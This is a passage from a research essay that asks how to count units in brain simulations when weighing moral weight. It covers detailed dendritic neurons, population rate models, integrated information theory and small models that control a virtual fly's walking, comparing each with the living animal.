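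Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. They simulated a cell receiving random input and trained networks of various sizes to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire. For an integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with one hidden unit was enough. For a detailed model of a rat pyramidal cell, like the one Amsalem and colleagues simplified, the only network they tried that fit well had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 units in all. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body.

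Most of this complexity came from the NMDA receptors. When the team removed them, one layer of 128 units was enough. A single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), says the full cell needs five to eight layers and reports that the network still worked well on inputs very different from those it was trained on.

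In the forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single*, St Jules (2021) takes this to mean that each biological neuron of this kind corresponds to about 1,000 artificial neurons. St Jules infers that people who overlook this correspondence probably underestimate the computational power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. By the same reasoning, one might count a detailed cell as hundreds of units.

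But 896 is an upper limit, because training may have missed a smaller network that could do the same job. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with components inspired by real neurons, which matched the spikes of a detailed pyramidal cell using a few thousand adjustable parameters instead of millions. The number of parts needed to imitate a cell therefore depends heavily on the kind of parts used.

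The cell is also less flexible than a free-standing network of 896 units. Beniaguev and colleagues note that learning in the cell could change only the network's input connections, which correspond to synapses. The other connections would stay fixed because they represent how this type of cell works. It's unclear how far the result applies to other neurons, because the team imitated a simulation of one type of cell from one species.

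### The same circuit with and without dendrites

Dendrites might matter a good deal to a single cell but less to the activity of a large network. The Allen Institute for Brain Science has compared versions of the same circuit with and without dendrites.

*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a 45,000-cell model of one layer of a mouse's visual cortex. The 10,000 cells in the middle had between 91 and 264 compartments each, and the 35,000 around them were point neurons. The team then replaced all the detailed cells with point neurons. They kept the same connections and inputs, and used the same procedure to tune both versions.

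Average firing rates stayed similar, excitatory cells still preferred stripes at particular angles, and most cells were still active for less of the time during natural movies than during moving stripes. The point versions were less accurate in other ways. In living mice, about 36% of the excitatory current that reaches these excitatory cells comes from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye. The share was 41% in the detailed model, 53% in one point version and 68% in another. A rhythm of about 20 cycles per second largely vanished in the point version whose synapses acted instantaneously. A similar but somewhat slower rhythm appeared in the version whose synapses took time to act, so the loss was probably due more to the synapses than to the missing dendrites.

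The 230,000-neuron model of mouse visual cortex mentioned earlier also comes from the Allen Institute. Billeh and colleagues published it in 2020 in two versions, one partly detailed and one made entirely of point neurons. According to the Allen Institute for Brain Science's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections. *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, which describes the software behind the model, reports that both versions resembled real mice in their firing rates and in how strongly cells preferred one direction of motion. The builders had tuned them on just half a second of grey screen and half a second of moving stripes. The point version can't be used to calculate the electric field around the cells, because that depends on where current enters and leaves each dendrite.

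These results suggest that much of a network's activity depends on its wiring and the timing of its synapses. But the layer 4 model is a weak test of what dendrites contribute. Even its detailed cells had active ion channels only in the cell body, so their dendrites could carry current but not produce spikes. Removing them removed little of the processing that Poirazi and colleagues described. The Allen team expects point neurons to miss effects such as NMDA spikes, which may matter for learning and for what a cell responds to.

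*Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* found that ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire models explained a median of 70% of the variance in the spike times of real neurons. But the input in that test was an electric current, so the result doesn't show how well the models would match neurons receiving input from thousands of synapses spread over a dendritic tree.

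### When the ranking reverses

Counting compartments instead of cells can change which of two simulations has the greater weight. Suppose one simulation is a hypothetical model of 2,000 mammalian neurons with 100 compartments each, and the other is a simulated fly brain with 139,000 point neurons. Counting cells gives the fly 1.6 millionths of a human's weight and the detailed model 0.02 millionths. Counting compartments, but still dividing by the number of human neurons, raises the detailed model to 2.3 millionths, more than the fly.

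| What one counts | Detailed model | Fly | Which has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 2,000 | 139,000 | Fly |
| Compartments, 100 per cell | 200,000 | 139,000 | Detailed model |
| Compartments, 50 per cell | 100,000 | 139,000 | Fly |
| Dendritic subunits, 40 per cell | 80,000 | 139,000 | Fly |
| Units in an imitating network, 896 per cell | 1,792,000 | 139,000 | Detailed model |

The figure of 40 subunits is one reading of "several dozen", and each point neuron in the fly model counts as one throughout. The detailed model's count exceeds the fly model's at 70 compartments per cell, so a modeller could reverse the ranking just by changing a setting for numerical accuracy.

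The same thing happens with simulations that researchers have run. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes a network of 12,500 cells that the Allen Institute built in two versions, one with compartments and one with each cell as a point. In the detailed version, the excitatory cells had 264 compartments each and the inhibitory cells had 121, for a total of 2.9 million. After the team adjusted the synapses, both versions produced a rhythm of about 20 cycles per second. The detailed version would have 21 times the weight of the whole fly if compartments were counted, but less than a tenth of the fly's weight if cells were counted.

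BAAIWorm is a simulation of *C. elegans* that models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes it as a model of a sensorimotor circuit (one that links sensing to movement) connected to a simulated body and environment. The body responds to the circuit's output, and what the body then encounters affects the circuit's next input. BAAIWorm represents 45% of the worm's neurons, well short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model. Counted by cells, its weight is 0.0016 millionths, compared with 0.0035 millionths for the complete worm. If compartments were counted instead, just three per cell would give the simulation 408 units and a greater weight than the worm's 302 neurons.

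In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million multicompartment neurons and 26 billion synapses. If each cell counts as one neuron, the model gets about 0.0105% of a human's weight. If each compartment counts instead, and each cell has 25, the model has 225 million units, more than the number of neurons in a chicken.

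### What to count in a detailed cell

Counting compartments is the hardest rule to defend. Although each compartment is a model unit, when a modeller cuts a short piece of dendrite in two, the halves have almost the same voltage, so the extra state variable adds almost no information. Even the relay neurons in Shriver's thought experiment pass a signal along, but an extra compartment may only change a result very slightly.

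Functional subunits are a more promising thing to count for someone who uses neuron count as a proxy for information processing, because their number depends on what the dendrites do, not on how finely the modeller divides them into compartments. A cell in the layer 4 model could have 264 compartments without having anything like the subunits that Poirazi and colleagues found, because its dendrites lack the active channels and NMDA receptors that would make their responses strongly S-shaped.

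A neuron's subunits are hard to count, partly because whether a branch behaves as a separate subunit can depend on its input. Amsalem and colleagues expect neurons in large circuits to receive fairly scattered input rather than tight clusters on particular branches, and their simplified cells work well for scattered input. The difference between a subunit and an ordinary stretch of dendrite is also a matter of degree.

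The reference brain needs a subunit count too, but multiplying 86 billion by 40 would give too high a figure, because most human neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are tiny granule cells with only about four short dendrites. As a rough illustration, if the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex have 40 subunits each and the other 70 billion neurons count once, the total is 710 billion. A living fly would then have a weight of 0.2 millionths instead of 1.6 if each of its neurons had one subunit, but about 1.6 millionths again if each had eight. None of these studies counts the subunits in a fly's neurons, so nobody can yet say which figure is closer.

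Counting cells avoids these problems. The result stays the same when a modeller changes the number of compartments, and the numerator and denominator both refer to neurons. One objection is that a cell with working dendrites then gets no more weight than a point neuron, even though it does more of what a real neuron does.

Adding dendrites can still strengthen the case for giving a simulated cell a neuron's full weight, because it makes the cell a more faithful replacement. But the upper limit from Chalmers's argument still applies, since a simulated cell replaces only one neuron, however many compartments it has. The imaginary model of 2,000 detailed cells would have at most 0.02 millionths of a human's weight. It would outrank the fly only if each of the fly's points deserved less than a seventieth of a neuron's weight.

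## Units that stand for groups of cells

Population units pose the opposite problem, because one unit stands for many cells. If a unit gives the average activity of 1,000 neurons, someone weighting the simulation by neuron count could count it as one neuron, 1,000, or something in between. It helps to know how a modeller reduces 1,000 cells to one unit and what detail is lost.

### From many voltages to one rate

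Take a pool of *n* similar neurons that all obey the leaky integrate-and-fire equation given earlier, and suppose that they all receive the same input. Subtracting one cell's equation from another's cancels the input and leaves

τ · d(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/d*t* = −(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

Any difference between the two voltages therefore dies away. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, as in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, it falls below 1% of its starting value within 100 milliseconds. If one ignores the reset after each spike, a single voltage *h* soon describes every cell in the pool.

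Now let *f*(*h*) be the average rate at which a cell with voltage *h* fires. The pool's activity *A* is the number of spikes in a short interval Δ*t*, divided by *n* · Δ*t*. In a large pool, *A* is very close to *f*(*h*). The cells also drive each other, so if *J* is the total strength of the connections that each cell receives from the pool,

τ · d*h*/d*t* = −*h* + μ + τ · *J* · *f*(*h*)

Here μ combines the resting voltage with the input from outside the pool, and this one equation replaces *n* equations. *Towards a theory of cortical columns* (Schwalger, Deger and Gerstner, 2016) analyses a slightly more realistic version in which a cell cannot fire again for a short time after a spike. The activity is then *f*(*h*) multiplied by the fraction of cells that are ready to fire. Wilson and Cowan had already derived this equation for an infinitely large pool.

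A finite pool fires at only roughly this rate. If the cells fire independently of each other at a given *h*, the number of spikes in the interval averages *n* · *A* · Δ*t*, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average. The typical relative error in *A* is therefore 1/√(*n* · *A* · Δ*t*). For cells that fire ten times per second, measured over 10 milliseconds, the error is 32% in a pool of 100, 10% in a pool of 1,000 and 3% in a pool of 10,000. Variation that all the cells share, such as a fluctuating input from another region, does not average out however large the pool is.

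The average does not record which cells fired. If 10 cells out of 1,000 fire at the same moment, they could be any of about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of 10, all of which give the same *A*. Losing this information is harmless if the cells are interchangeable, but it matters a great deal if the rest of the brain responds differently to different sets.

### An exact reduction, and one for small pools

The derivation above is approximate because it ignores the reset. Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, found a case in which no approximation is necessary. Their cells are quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, whose voltage obeys d*V*/d*t* = *V*² + *I* and so accelerates towards a spike. For the whole population, two equations are enough:

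d*r*/d*t* = Δ/π + 2*rv*

d*v*/d*t* = *v*² + η + *Jr* + *I* − π²*r*²

The variables are the firing rate *r* and the average voltage *v*, in rescaled units, and *I* is now the input that all the cells share. Each cell also has its own fixed excitability, and η and Δ are the centre and half-width of the distribution of excitability across the population.

The result assumes that every neuron connects to every other, synapses act instantly, levels of excitability follow a Lorentzian distribution (a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails), and the population is infinitely large. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* cautions that "exact" here means equal to this infinite network, not to circuits of spiking neurons in general.

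The two equations describe an infinite number of neurons, but in practice 10,000 is close enough. When Montbrió and colleagues applied a step of current to a simulation of that size, the equations reproduced the ringing in the firing rate that followed. Older rate models miss this ringing, which arises because many cells briefly fire together. Under a rapidly oscillating input, the population became chaotic. The equations and the simulated neurons then soon diverged from the same starting values of *r* and *v*, although both kept behaving in the same irregular way.

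Pools in real brains are much smaller. Schwalger and colleagues put the number of neurons of one type in a cortical column, a small block of cortex, at 50 to 2,000. They derived equations for pools of this size that include the random variation. Their method draws one random number per pool in each time step, while an ordinary simulation draws one per neuron. They tested it on a column of about 80,000 neurons in eight pools. Simulating ten seconds of activity took 13.5 minutes cell by cell and 6.6 seconds with the pool equations, and the pools' activity had the same statistics in both.

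The random variation can change what a network does. Schwalger and colleagues built a network in which two excitatory pools compete, so that either can be active while the other is quiet. An infinite network would stay in one state forever, but with finite pools the noise repeatedly switches it between the two. The pool equations reproduced these switches. The equations fail for small pools with sparse connections and become less accurate when synapses are strong, because the cells' inputs then differ too much for an average to represent them.

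Unlike a point-neuron simulation, neither reduction contains a definite number of neurons. In Schwalger and colleagues' equations, the modeller sets the pool size, and a pool of 2,000 takes no more computation than a pool of 50. Montbrió and colleagues' equations describe infinitely many neurons, so counting every represented neuron would give two equations infinite weight. The sensible figure is the number of cells in the piece of brain that the modeller meant to represent, but that number has to come from outside the simulation.

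### A fly brain in 512 groups

Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, pooled the neurons of a fly. The model starts from the completed connectome of Dorkenwald and colleagues. Park dropped the optic lobes, the photoreceptors and the cells that carry signals from the central brain back to the visual system. Park then grouped the remaining neurons by cell type and side of the brain, although some types in the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, form one group across both sides.

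Park then kept 512 of these groups. Some were required, including smell and taste neurons, dopamine neurons, cells that detect looming objects and named descending neurons such as DNa02. The rest were the groups that scored highest for lying on paths from the senses to the descending neurons. Each group has one rate, which moves at every step towards a value set by its total input, much as in the rate equation above. There are 14,989 connections between the groups.

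The 512 groups cover 8,541 neurons, or about 17 each on average. Group sizes must vary a lot, because a type like DNa02 has a single cell on each side of the brain. Park also models 1,000 Kenyon cells individually. Averaging them would hide which ones respond to an odor. An early version of the model clustered them, but Park replaced the clusters with individually wired cells.

The number of neurons this model represents is unclear. The formula for the brain's energy use in Park's simulated flies starts from 13,718 neurons. This total includes the 8,541 neurons in the groups and 5,177 Kenyon cells, although the model has only 1,000 Kenyon cells. Each group also has a size factor that multiplies its output and can evolve to anywhere between 0.14 and 7.4. The neuron count in the formula changes with this factor, so it can rise by thousands while the number of units stays the same.

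| What one counts in Park's fly | Count | Weight, in millionths of a human's |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,512 | 0.018 |
| Cells in the groups, plus 1,000 Kenyon cells | 9,541 | 0.11 |
| Cells in the groups, plus 5,177 Kenyon cells | 13,718 | 0.16 |
| The same, with every size factor at its maximum | 68,000 | 0.79 |
| All neurons in the living fly's brain | 139,255 | 1.62 |

Park wanted to know whether the fly's real wiring was a better starting point for evolution than random wiring. Populations of 512 simulated flies searched for food over 600 generations in four kinds of world. The worlds differed in whether a predator chased the flies and whether some of the food was toxic. A fly's fitness depended mostly on what it ate and whether it survived. Park repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

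At the last test, flies whose connections had been shuffled in either of two standard ways were fitter than flies with the real connectome, by 0.22 and 0.20 units, but averaged over the whole run there was no detectable difference. The shuffled flies probably did better because shuffling sent nearly 11% of the smell neurons' output straight to descending neurons, which gave the flies a quick reflex for following odors. In the connectome, the figure is 0.012%.

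Park therefore tried two more shuffles that did not change any connection from a sensory group or to a descending group. The connectome differed from these controls by +0.002 and −0.074, both within the margin of 0.10 that Park had chosen as negligible. Adding the shortcuts to the real wiring raised its fitness by 0.44. In a later experiment, flies with the added shortcuts scored 0.60 higher than flies in which Park had rewired the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts.

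These experiments give little support to the idea that each unit does the work of its 17 or so cells. The flies relied on the connections in the interior of the network, since scrambling them after evolution cut fitness by about half. But a network that evolved from a random interior did about as well as one that started with the real fly's wiring. In the point-neuron model of Shiu and colleagues, by contrast, shuffling the connection strengths almost always stopped sugar from triggering the feeding neuron. Park's task may be too easy to reveal what the real wiring is for, and Park suggests trying one that requires learning, which no version of these flies showed for particular odors. All the versions have the same groups and the same number of connections, so counting neurons gives them the same weight at the start of evolution.

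### Shared parameters, separate states

A model can treat cells of the same type alike without merging them into one unit. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated the parts of the fly's optic lobe that detect motion, using 45,669 units of 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections. All units of a type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse depends only on the types of the two cells it joins. The model therefore has only 734 free parameters, which the team fitted by training the network to detect motion in videos.

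Each unit still has its own voltage. The model repeats the same circuit in 721 columns, each covering a different part of the scene, so two cells of the same type usually do different things at any moment. The units correspond to single neurons, except that one giant cell, CT1, has separate units in every column. This gives a weight of about 0.53 millionths.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the network and compared them with recordings from real flies. Together, the versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. The team also tested how far they could merge the cell types. The T4 cells, which detect moving bright edges, come in four subtypes, each tuned to one direction. Giving all four the same parameters did not worsen the predictions, because the subtypes still differed in their wiring. Reducing the 64 types to three broad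 classes (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions as poor as those of a network with random parameters.

Merging the cells' states would impair the network far more. If each cell type had one unit that averaged over all the columns, the 64 units would represent as many neurons as before, but the network would respond only to the overall brightness of the scene. It could not tell leftward motion from rightward, although the circuit's function is to detect the direction of motion.

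The count depends on whether the cells can be in different states, so sharing parameters is no reason to lower it. All the units in Shiu and colleagues' model also share the same constants, and living neurons of one type presumably resemble each other for similar reasons.

### One, 1,000 or something in between

Suppose a unit has a single rate and represents 1,000 cells. The argument for counting it as one neuron is that the simulation doesn't distinguish between the cells. The unit adds up its inputs and outputs one number, as a point neuron does, and the figure of 1,000 is only a label or a setting. If neurons matter because they process information, a label should not add weight. The drawback of this rule is that a model of the whole human brain with one unit for every 1,000 neurons would have a thousandth of a human's weight, even if average activity turned out to be all that mattered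 for welfare.

Counting the unit as 1,000 makes sense if what matters is the job it does. If the rest of a brain responds only to the pool's total output, a surgeon could replace the living pool with a device that runs the rate equation, and the rest of the brain would work much as before. Like counting cells in a detailed model, this count doesn't depend on how coarse a description the modeller chooses. Supporters can add that living brains contain much repetition too. Montbrió and colleagues note that many cells in the sensory cortex respond alike, and the human total of 86 billion includes all of them.

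However, this credits the model with differences between cells that it does not contain. Two living neurons that usually fire together can start to fire at different times, for instance if learning strengthens a synapse on one of them. A population unit cannot represent this. The blind 64-unit version of the visual model would keep its full weight of about half a millionth. Someone could also raise a simulation's weight by entering a larger pool size, which is even easier than adding Shriver's chain of relay neurons.

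The remaining option is to count the independently varying quantities that the unit preserves. Each of Park's groups has one, its rate, and Montbrió and colleagues' population has two. Schwalger and colleagues' pools have more, because their equations also track how many cells fired at each recent moment and so how many are ready to fire again. This count reflects exactly the detail that a model retains, and cutting a dendrite into more compartments would not raise it.

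The human brain would need the same treatment, and its neurons don't vary independently either. If every pair of cells in a pool of *n* has the same correlation ρ, a common measure of the effective number of independent quantities is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ²)

For 1,000 cells, this gives 91 if the correlation is 0.1 and only 4 if it is 0.5. The human denominator could therefore be far below 86 billion, but nobody has measured it for a whole brain. It would also depend on what the brain was doing.

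Counting independent quantities fits the information-processing rationale best, though nobody can yet turn it into a proper ratio. Simple rate models have one or two such quantities per unit, so counting each unit as one is a reasonable approximation. The figure of 1,000 is better treated as an upper limit, for the same reason that a perfect replacement for one neuron should count for at most one. Park's fly would then have a weight of at most 0.16 millionths with its original group sizes, and probably much closer to 0.018 millionths. A smaller human denominator would raise the lower figure.

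### Integrated information theory and the real units

All three answers take the simulation's units as given. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, instead offers a rule for identifying which units a physical system really has. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version. The theory holds that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system, and that a system can have an experience only if it affects itself as a whole in a way that its separate parts do not.

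Integrated information, written φ, measures this. In simplified form, for the system's effect on its own next state,

φ = *p* · log₂(*p* / *p*_cut)

Here *p* is the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state, and *p*_cut is the same probability after noise replaces the signals crossing a cut through the system. φ is 1 if the cut lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2, and 0 if the cut leaves it unchanged. The theory applies the same calculation to the system's past state and takes the smaller result, using the cut at the system's weakest point.

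Only the set of units with the highest φ is conscious, and the theory rules out any other set that overlaps with it. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, a pair of units scores 0.17, the pair plus a third unit scores 0.13, and one member of the pair alone scores 0.06, so only the pair counts as an entity.

*Integrated information theory* (2026) explains that the groupings that matter are those that maximise integrated information (φ), so the real units of a brain might be neurons, parts of neurons or pools of neurons. Noise lowers φ, and averaging over a pool reduces noise, so pooling could raise φ. But pooling also reduces the number of states that the system can distinguish, which lowers φ. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) analyses a system of two units and finds that treating them as one may or may not raise φ, depending on how predictably they behave.

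If the units of a living brain, under integrated information theory, were pools of cells rather than single cells, a pool of 1,000 cells would count as one unit in the animal as well as in the model. The human brain's 86 billion neurons would then be the wrong denominator. Even so, a supporter of the theory would have no reason to weight by the number of units. In the theory, the quantity of consciousness is the sum of φ over all the causes and effects in the structure, and two systems with the same number of units can differ greatly in this total.

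The theory is much less favorable to software, because it considers only the physical machine and not what the program represents. A transistor's next state depends on only a few other transistors. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a computer would probably break down into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever program it runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch accept the consequence that a digital simulation of a human brain, accurate down to every neuron and synapse, would experience nothing. The evidence for this comes from small examples, such as one in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025), where a toy computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a very different structure of causes and effects.

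On this view, none of the units in ordinary software counts, whether it is a population unit, a point neuron or a multicompartment cell. The objection is to the computer's physical organisation, not to silicon. An artificial brain whose components affected each other as neurons do could be conscious, and we would again have to decide how to count its parts.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that experience depends on what a system's parts do and how they interact, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers's replacement argument supports this view, but much of it is compatible with integrated information theory. His chips are separate physical devices, one for each neuron, so a brain made of them might keep the causal structure that the theory requires. To argue that software could have experiences too, a functionalist has to move the chips' work, one chip at a time, onto a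 single shared processor. Behavior would stay the same throughout, and the functionalist can ask at which step the experience is supposed to have faded.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that, once the scale of description is fixed, a brain and a simulation with the same internal organisation at that scale share whatever properties matter for consciousness. The paper leaves open how to choose the scale, but mentions integrated information as one possible criterion. A functionalist could therefore use integrated information theory's method of finding the right scale while rejecting its conclusion about computers. The definition of an emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues use also leaves the scale open.

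This reply is a stronger defence of point neurons than of population units. The functionalist argument covers a good rate model if the right scale is the pool, because the model then has the brain's organisation. If the right scale is the single neuron, the model's organisation differs from the brain's, and the argument gives no reason to think that the model shares the brain's experiences. In that case, only the Kenyon cells and the single-neuron groups in Park's fly could match the animal cell for cell.

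## Small models that reproduce a fly's behavior

Each unit in Park's fly represents a single cell or a group of cells in the fly's brain. In other simulated flies, a few hundred or a few thousand units control walking, and in some of these flies no unit represents a fly neuron. These are compressed models, which reproduce chosen behavior or activity with fewer units than the animal has neurons.

The moral conclusions we can draw from small networks that reproduce a fly's behavior depend on what those networks do and how much of the behavior is produced outside them. Some people might conclude that a network deserves the fly's moral weight if it makes a virtual fly walk like a real one, however few units it has. Others might conclude the opposite: if so few units are enough, the fly itself doesn't need most of its neurons, and those neurons should add nothing to its weight.

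### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

One of these networks simulates a different animal, *C. elegans*. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues used it to control the body of a fly, which they meant as a warning. The team posted the work two weeks after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

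The body is a physics model with 42 motors in its legs and 148 sensors, which measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast these change. The brain has one unit for each of the worm's 302 neurons: 82 sensory neurons, 140 motor neurons and 80 interneurons, which link other neurons. The connection strengths come from the worm's synapse counts. A decoder, which is an artificial neural network, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints.

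The team mixed the 148 sensor readings at random and sent them to the worm's sensory neurons, ignoring what each cell normally detects. They trained only the decoder, not this link or the worm's network, to imitate the recorded joint movements of real walking flies. They used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts to earn more reward.

After training, the virtual fly walked in a way that Brunton and colleagues call highly realistic, both in the movement of each joint and in the coordination of the legs. They support this with a video and a plot comparing its joint angles with those of real flies, but they give no overall measure of the error. They conclude that the model is biologically meaningless and reveals nothing about worms or flies. In their view, the worm's network just gives the decoder a rich enough mixture of signals, and a randomly connected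 network would do equally well because all the learning happens in the decoder.

Three reviewers for the journal eLife, whose comments appear with *The digital sphinx*, welcomed the warning but found gaps in the argument. The team had not tried a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some simpler source of signals, so the claim that any of these would work was only a guess. The team also had not measured how hard it is to imitate a steady gait. If it is easy, success shows little about the network. Two reviewers added that a worm's circuits also produce rhythms, since the worm moves by undulating, so the decoder may have exploited something biologically real. One of them therefore doubted that the model was meaningless, and suspected that a worm's connectome would do worse at tasks without a rhythm, such as navigating by sight.

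Brunton and colleagues partly answer the point about rhythm by attributing the cyclic activity of the worm's neurons to the sensors, which feed the rhythm of the moving legs back into the network. That makes it less likely that the worm contributes anything special, but only the missing controls could rule it out. Two outside researchers expect the controls to support the team. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to a fly's body the way Eon Systems did it. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought that even 300 neurons provide enough variety for a decoder to find a usable pattern.

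### Networks trained from scratch

A controller does not need a connectome. Turaga's group and Google DeepMind had already built a virtual fly that walks and flies using an ordinary artificial neural network. Roman Vaxenburg, who described the network as "like a little brain", trained it to imitate the movements of real flies in video recordings, according to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024). Given a command such as "walk forward at this speed", the network computes how to move each joint.

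The controllers for walking and flight have far fewer units than a fly's brain has neurons. The walking controller has four layers of 512 units, or 2,048 in all, and the flight controller has three layers of 256, or 768. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report these sizes in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They used the two controllers to train a much larger one, FlyGM.

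FlyGM has one unit for each of the roughly 139,000 neurons in the completed fly connectome. Each unit stores 32 numbers, adds up the signals that arrive along the fly's connections, and updates its numbers by a rule that all the units share. Additional adjustable numbers let each unit respond in its own way. An encoder supplies the input, and a decoder turns the activity of the output neurons into leg movements. The team first trained FlyGM to copy Vaxenburg's controllers, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The walking controller it copied has 2,048 units.

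Jin and colleagues compared FlyGM with three other networks that they trained in the same way. The first was the connectome with its connections shuffled so that each neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs. The second was a completely random network with the same number of units and connections. The third was an ordinary network of 2,048 units, like Vaxenburg's. They measured how many degrees the virtual fly's orientation was off target at a walking speed of 3 centimetres per second.

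| Controller | Error walking straight | Error on a gentle turn | Error on a sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.6° | 6.4° | 8.3° |
| FlyGM with all connections equally strong | 5.9° | 6.9° | 11.0° |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8° | 9.7° | 13.6° |
| Random network | 11.3° | 17.5° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary network of 2,048 units | 7.2° | 8.9° | 13.9° |

The real wiring did best, but the main comparison overstates its advantage. FlyGM had connections of different strengths, some excitatory and some inhibitory, while every connection in the shuffled and random networks had a strength of one. It is fairer to compare the shuffled network with the version of FlyGM that has equal connections. That version's lead on the sharp turn is 2.6 degrees, about half the full version's lead.

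Other studies have found no such benefit. Park's flies evolved about equally well from real and scrambled interiors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes a pilot with the circuit that a fly uses as a compass. Over 40 time steps, trained networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring held a heading as well as those with real wiring. Real wiring may help with some tasks, but a trained network can often work without it.

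FlyGM's units correspond to fly neurons in their place in the connectome, but hardly in their function. The encoder compresses all the virtual fly's sensory input into a short list of numbers and sends the same list to every sensory neuron, so a taste neuron receives information about the leg joints. FlyGM also treats glutamate as an excitatory transmitter, although other connectome models of the fly treat it as inhibitory. The virtual fly still walks, presumably because training compensates for such errors.

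More realistic units do not guarantee better behavior. When Jin and colleagues used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in the ordinary 2,048-unit design, the virtual fly never learned a stable gait.

Training a model on data from experiments on an animal's cells can link the model's units more closely to those cells. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (Cowley et al., 2024) describes a network that predicts how a courting male fly will move and sing from what he sees. All the visual information passes through a bottleneck of 23 units, one for each of 23 types of neuron that carry signals out of the optic lobe. The researchers silenced one type at a time in living males and switched off the matching unit when training on data from those males. Each unit therefore had to affect the model's behavior as its cell type affects the fly's. Since each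 type contains many cells, the 23 units are population units.

### Pruning a walking circuit

Another way to get a small model is to start with the animal's wiring and remove neurons until the model fails at a chosen task. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* to find the source of the fly's stepping rhythm. They simulated 4,604 neurons that control the front legs of a male fly, including 144 motor neurons. Each simulated neuron has one state variable, its firing rate. Nobody has measured the electrical properties of most of these cells, so the team drew values at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times.

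A steady input to a descending neuron called DNg100 made some of the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically, at about the rate real flies step. The team then silenced interneurons one at a time, picking at random but favouring the less active ones. They scored the rhythm from 0 (none) to 1 (perfectly regular). If the score stayed above 0.5, they left the neuron silenced, and otherwise they restored it. A run ended when they could not silence any remaining interneuron without losing the rhythm.

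The same three interneurons remained in 62% of 1,024 runs. DNg100 excites one of them, E1, which excites E2, and E2 excites an inhibitory cell, I1. After a delay, I1 suppresses E1 and E2, which cuts off the excitation to I1. I1 then falls silent too, and the cycle starts again.

The reduced circuit has 148 neurons: these three interneurons, DNg100 and all 144 motor neurons. The team excluded DNg100 and the motor neurons from pruning because they are interface neurons, which take the model's input or provide its output. In the full network, DNg100 usually activates only two to five motor neurons, so most of the 148 neurons probably do nothing in the reduced circuit. The total therefore depends much more on how the team set up the task than on how many neurons a rhythm needs.

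The pruned network loses some of the animal's abilities. In the full network, a stronger input to DNg100 produces faster stepping. Pugliese and colleagues confirmed this by using light to activate DNg100 in headless flies on a treadmill. Brighter light made the flies step faster. The three remaining interneurons still produce a rhythm, but its speed no longer depends on the strength of the input. Even the full network does not coordinate the timing of the left and right legs.

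In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested the reduced circuit on 32 new sets of random cell properties. It passed all 32, and its rhythm score was on average only 0.017 below the full network's. The 145 interface neurons alone failed every time, as did the circuit with any one of its three interneurons removed. Replacing an interneuron with its counterpart of the same type on the other side of the body also failed. The circuit therefore needs these three interneurons, and a random set of three cannot replace them.

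Mahdavi and colleagues also asked whether a different task would need different neurons. In one task, the active motor neurons had to oscillate strongly on average. In the other, at least half as many motor neurons had to oscillate as in the full network. The search could remove any neuron outside the interface, and it kept ten of these for the first task and four for the second. Only three of the 11 different neurons were in both sets.

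This probably exaggerates the difference between the tasks, because the search doesn't always find the smallest set. For the average-strength task, the search kept ten neurons, even though Pugliese and colleagues' three neurons are enough. The shared neurons include E1 and E2, and both tasks score the same motor activity in slightly different ways.

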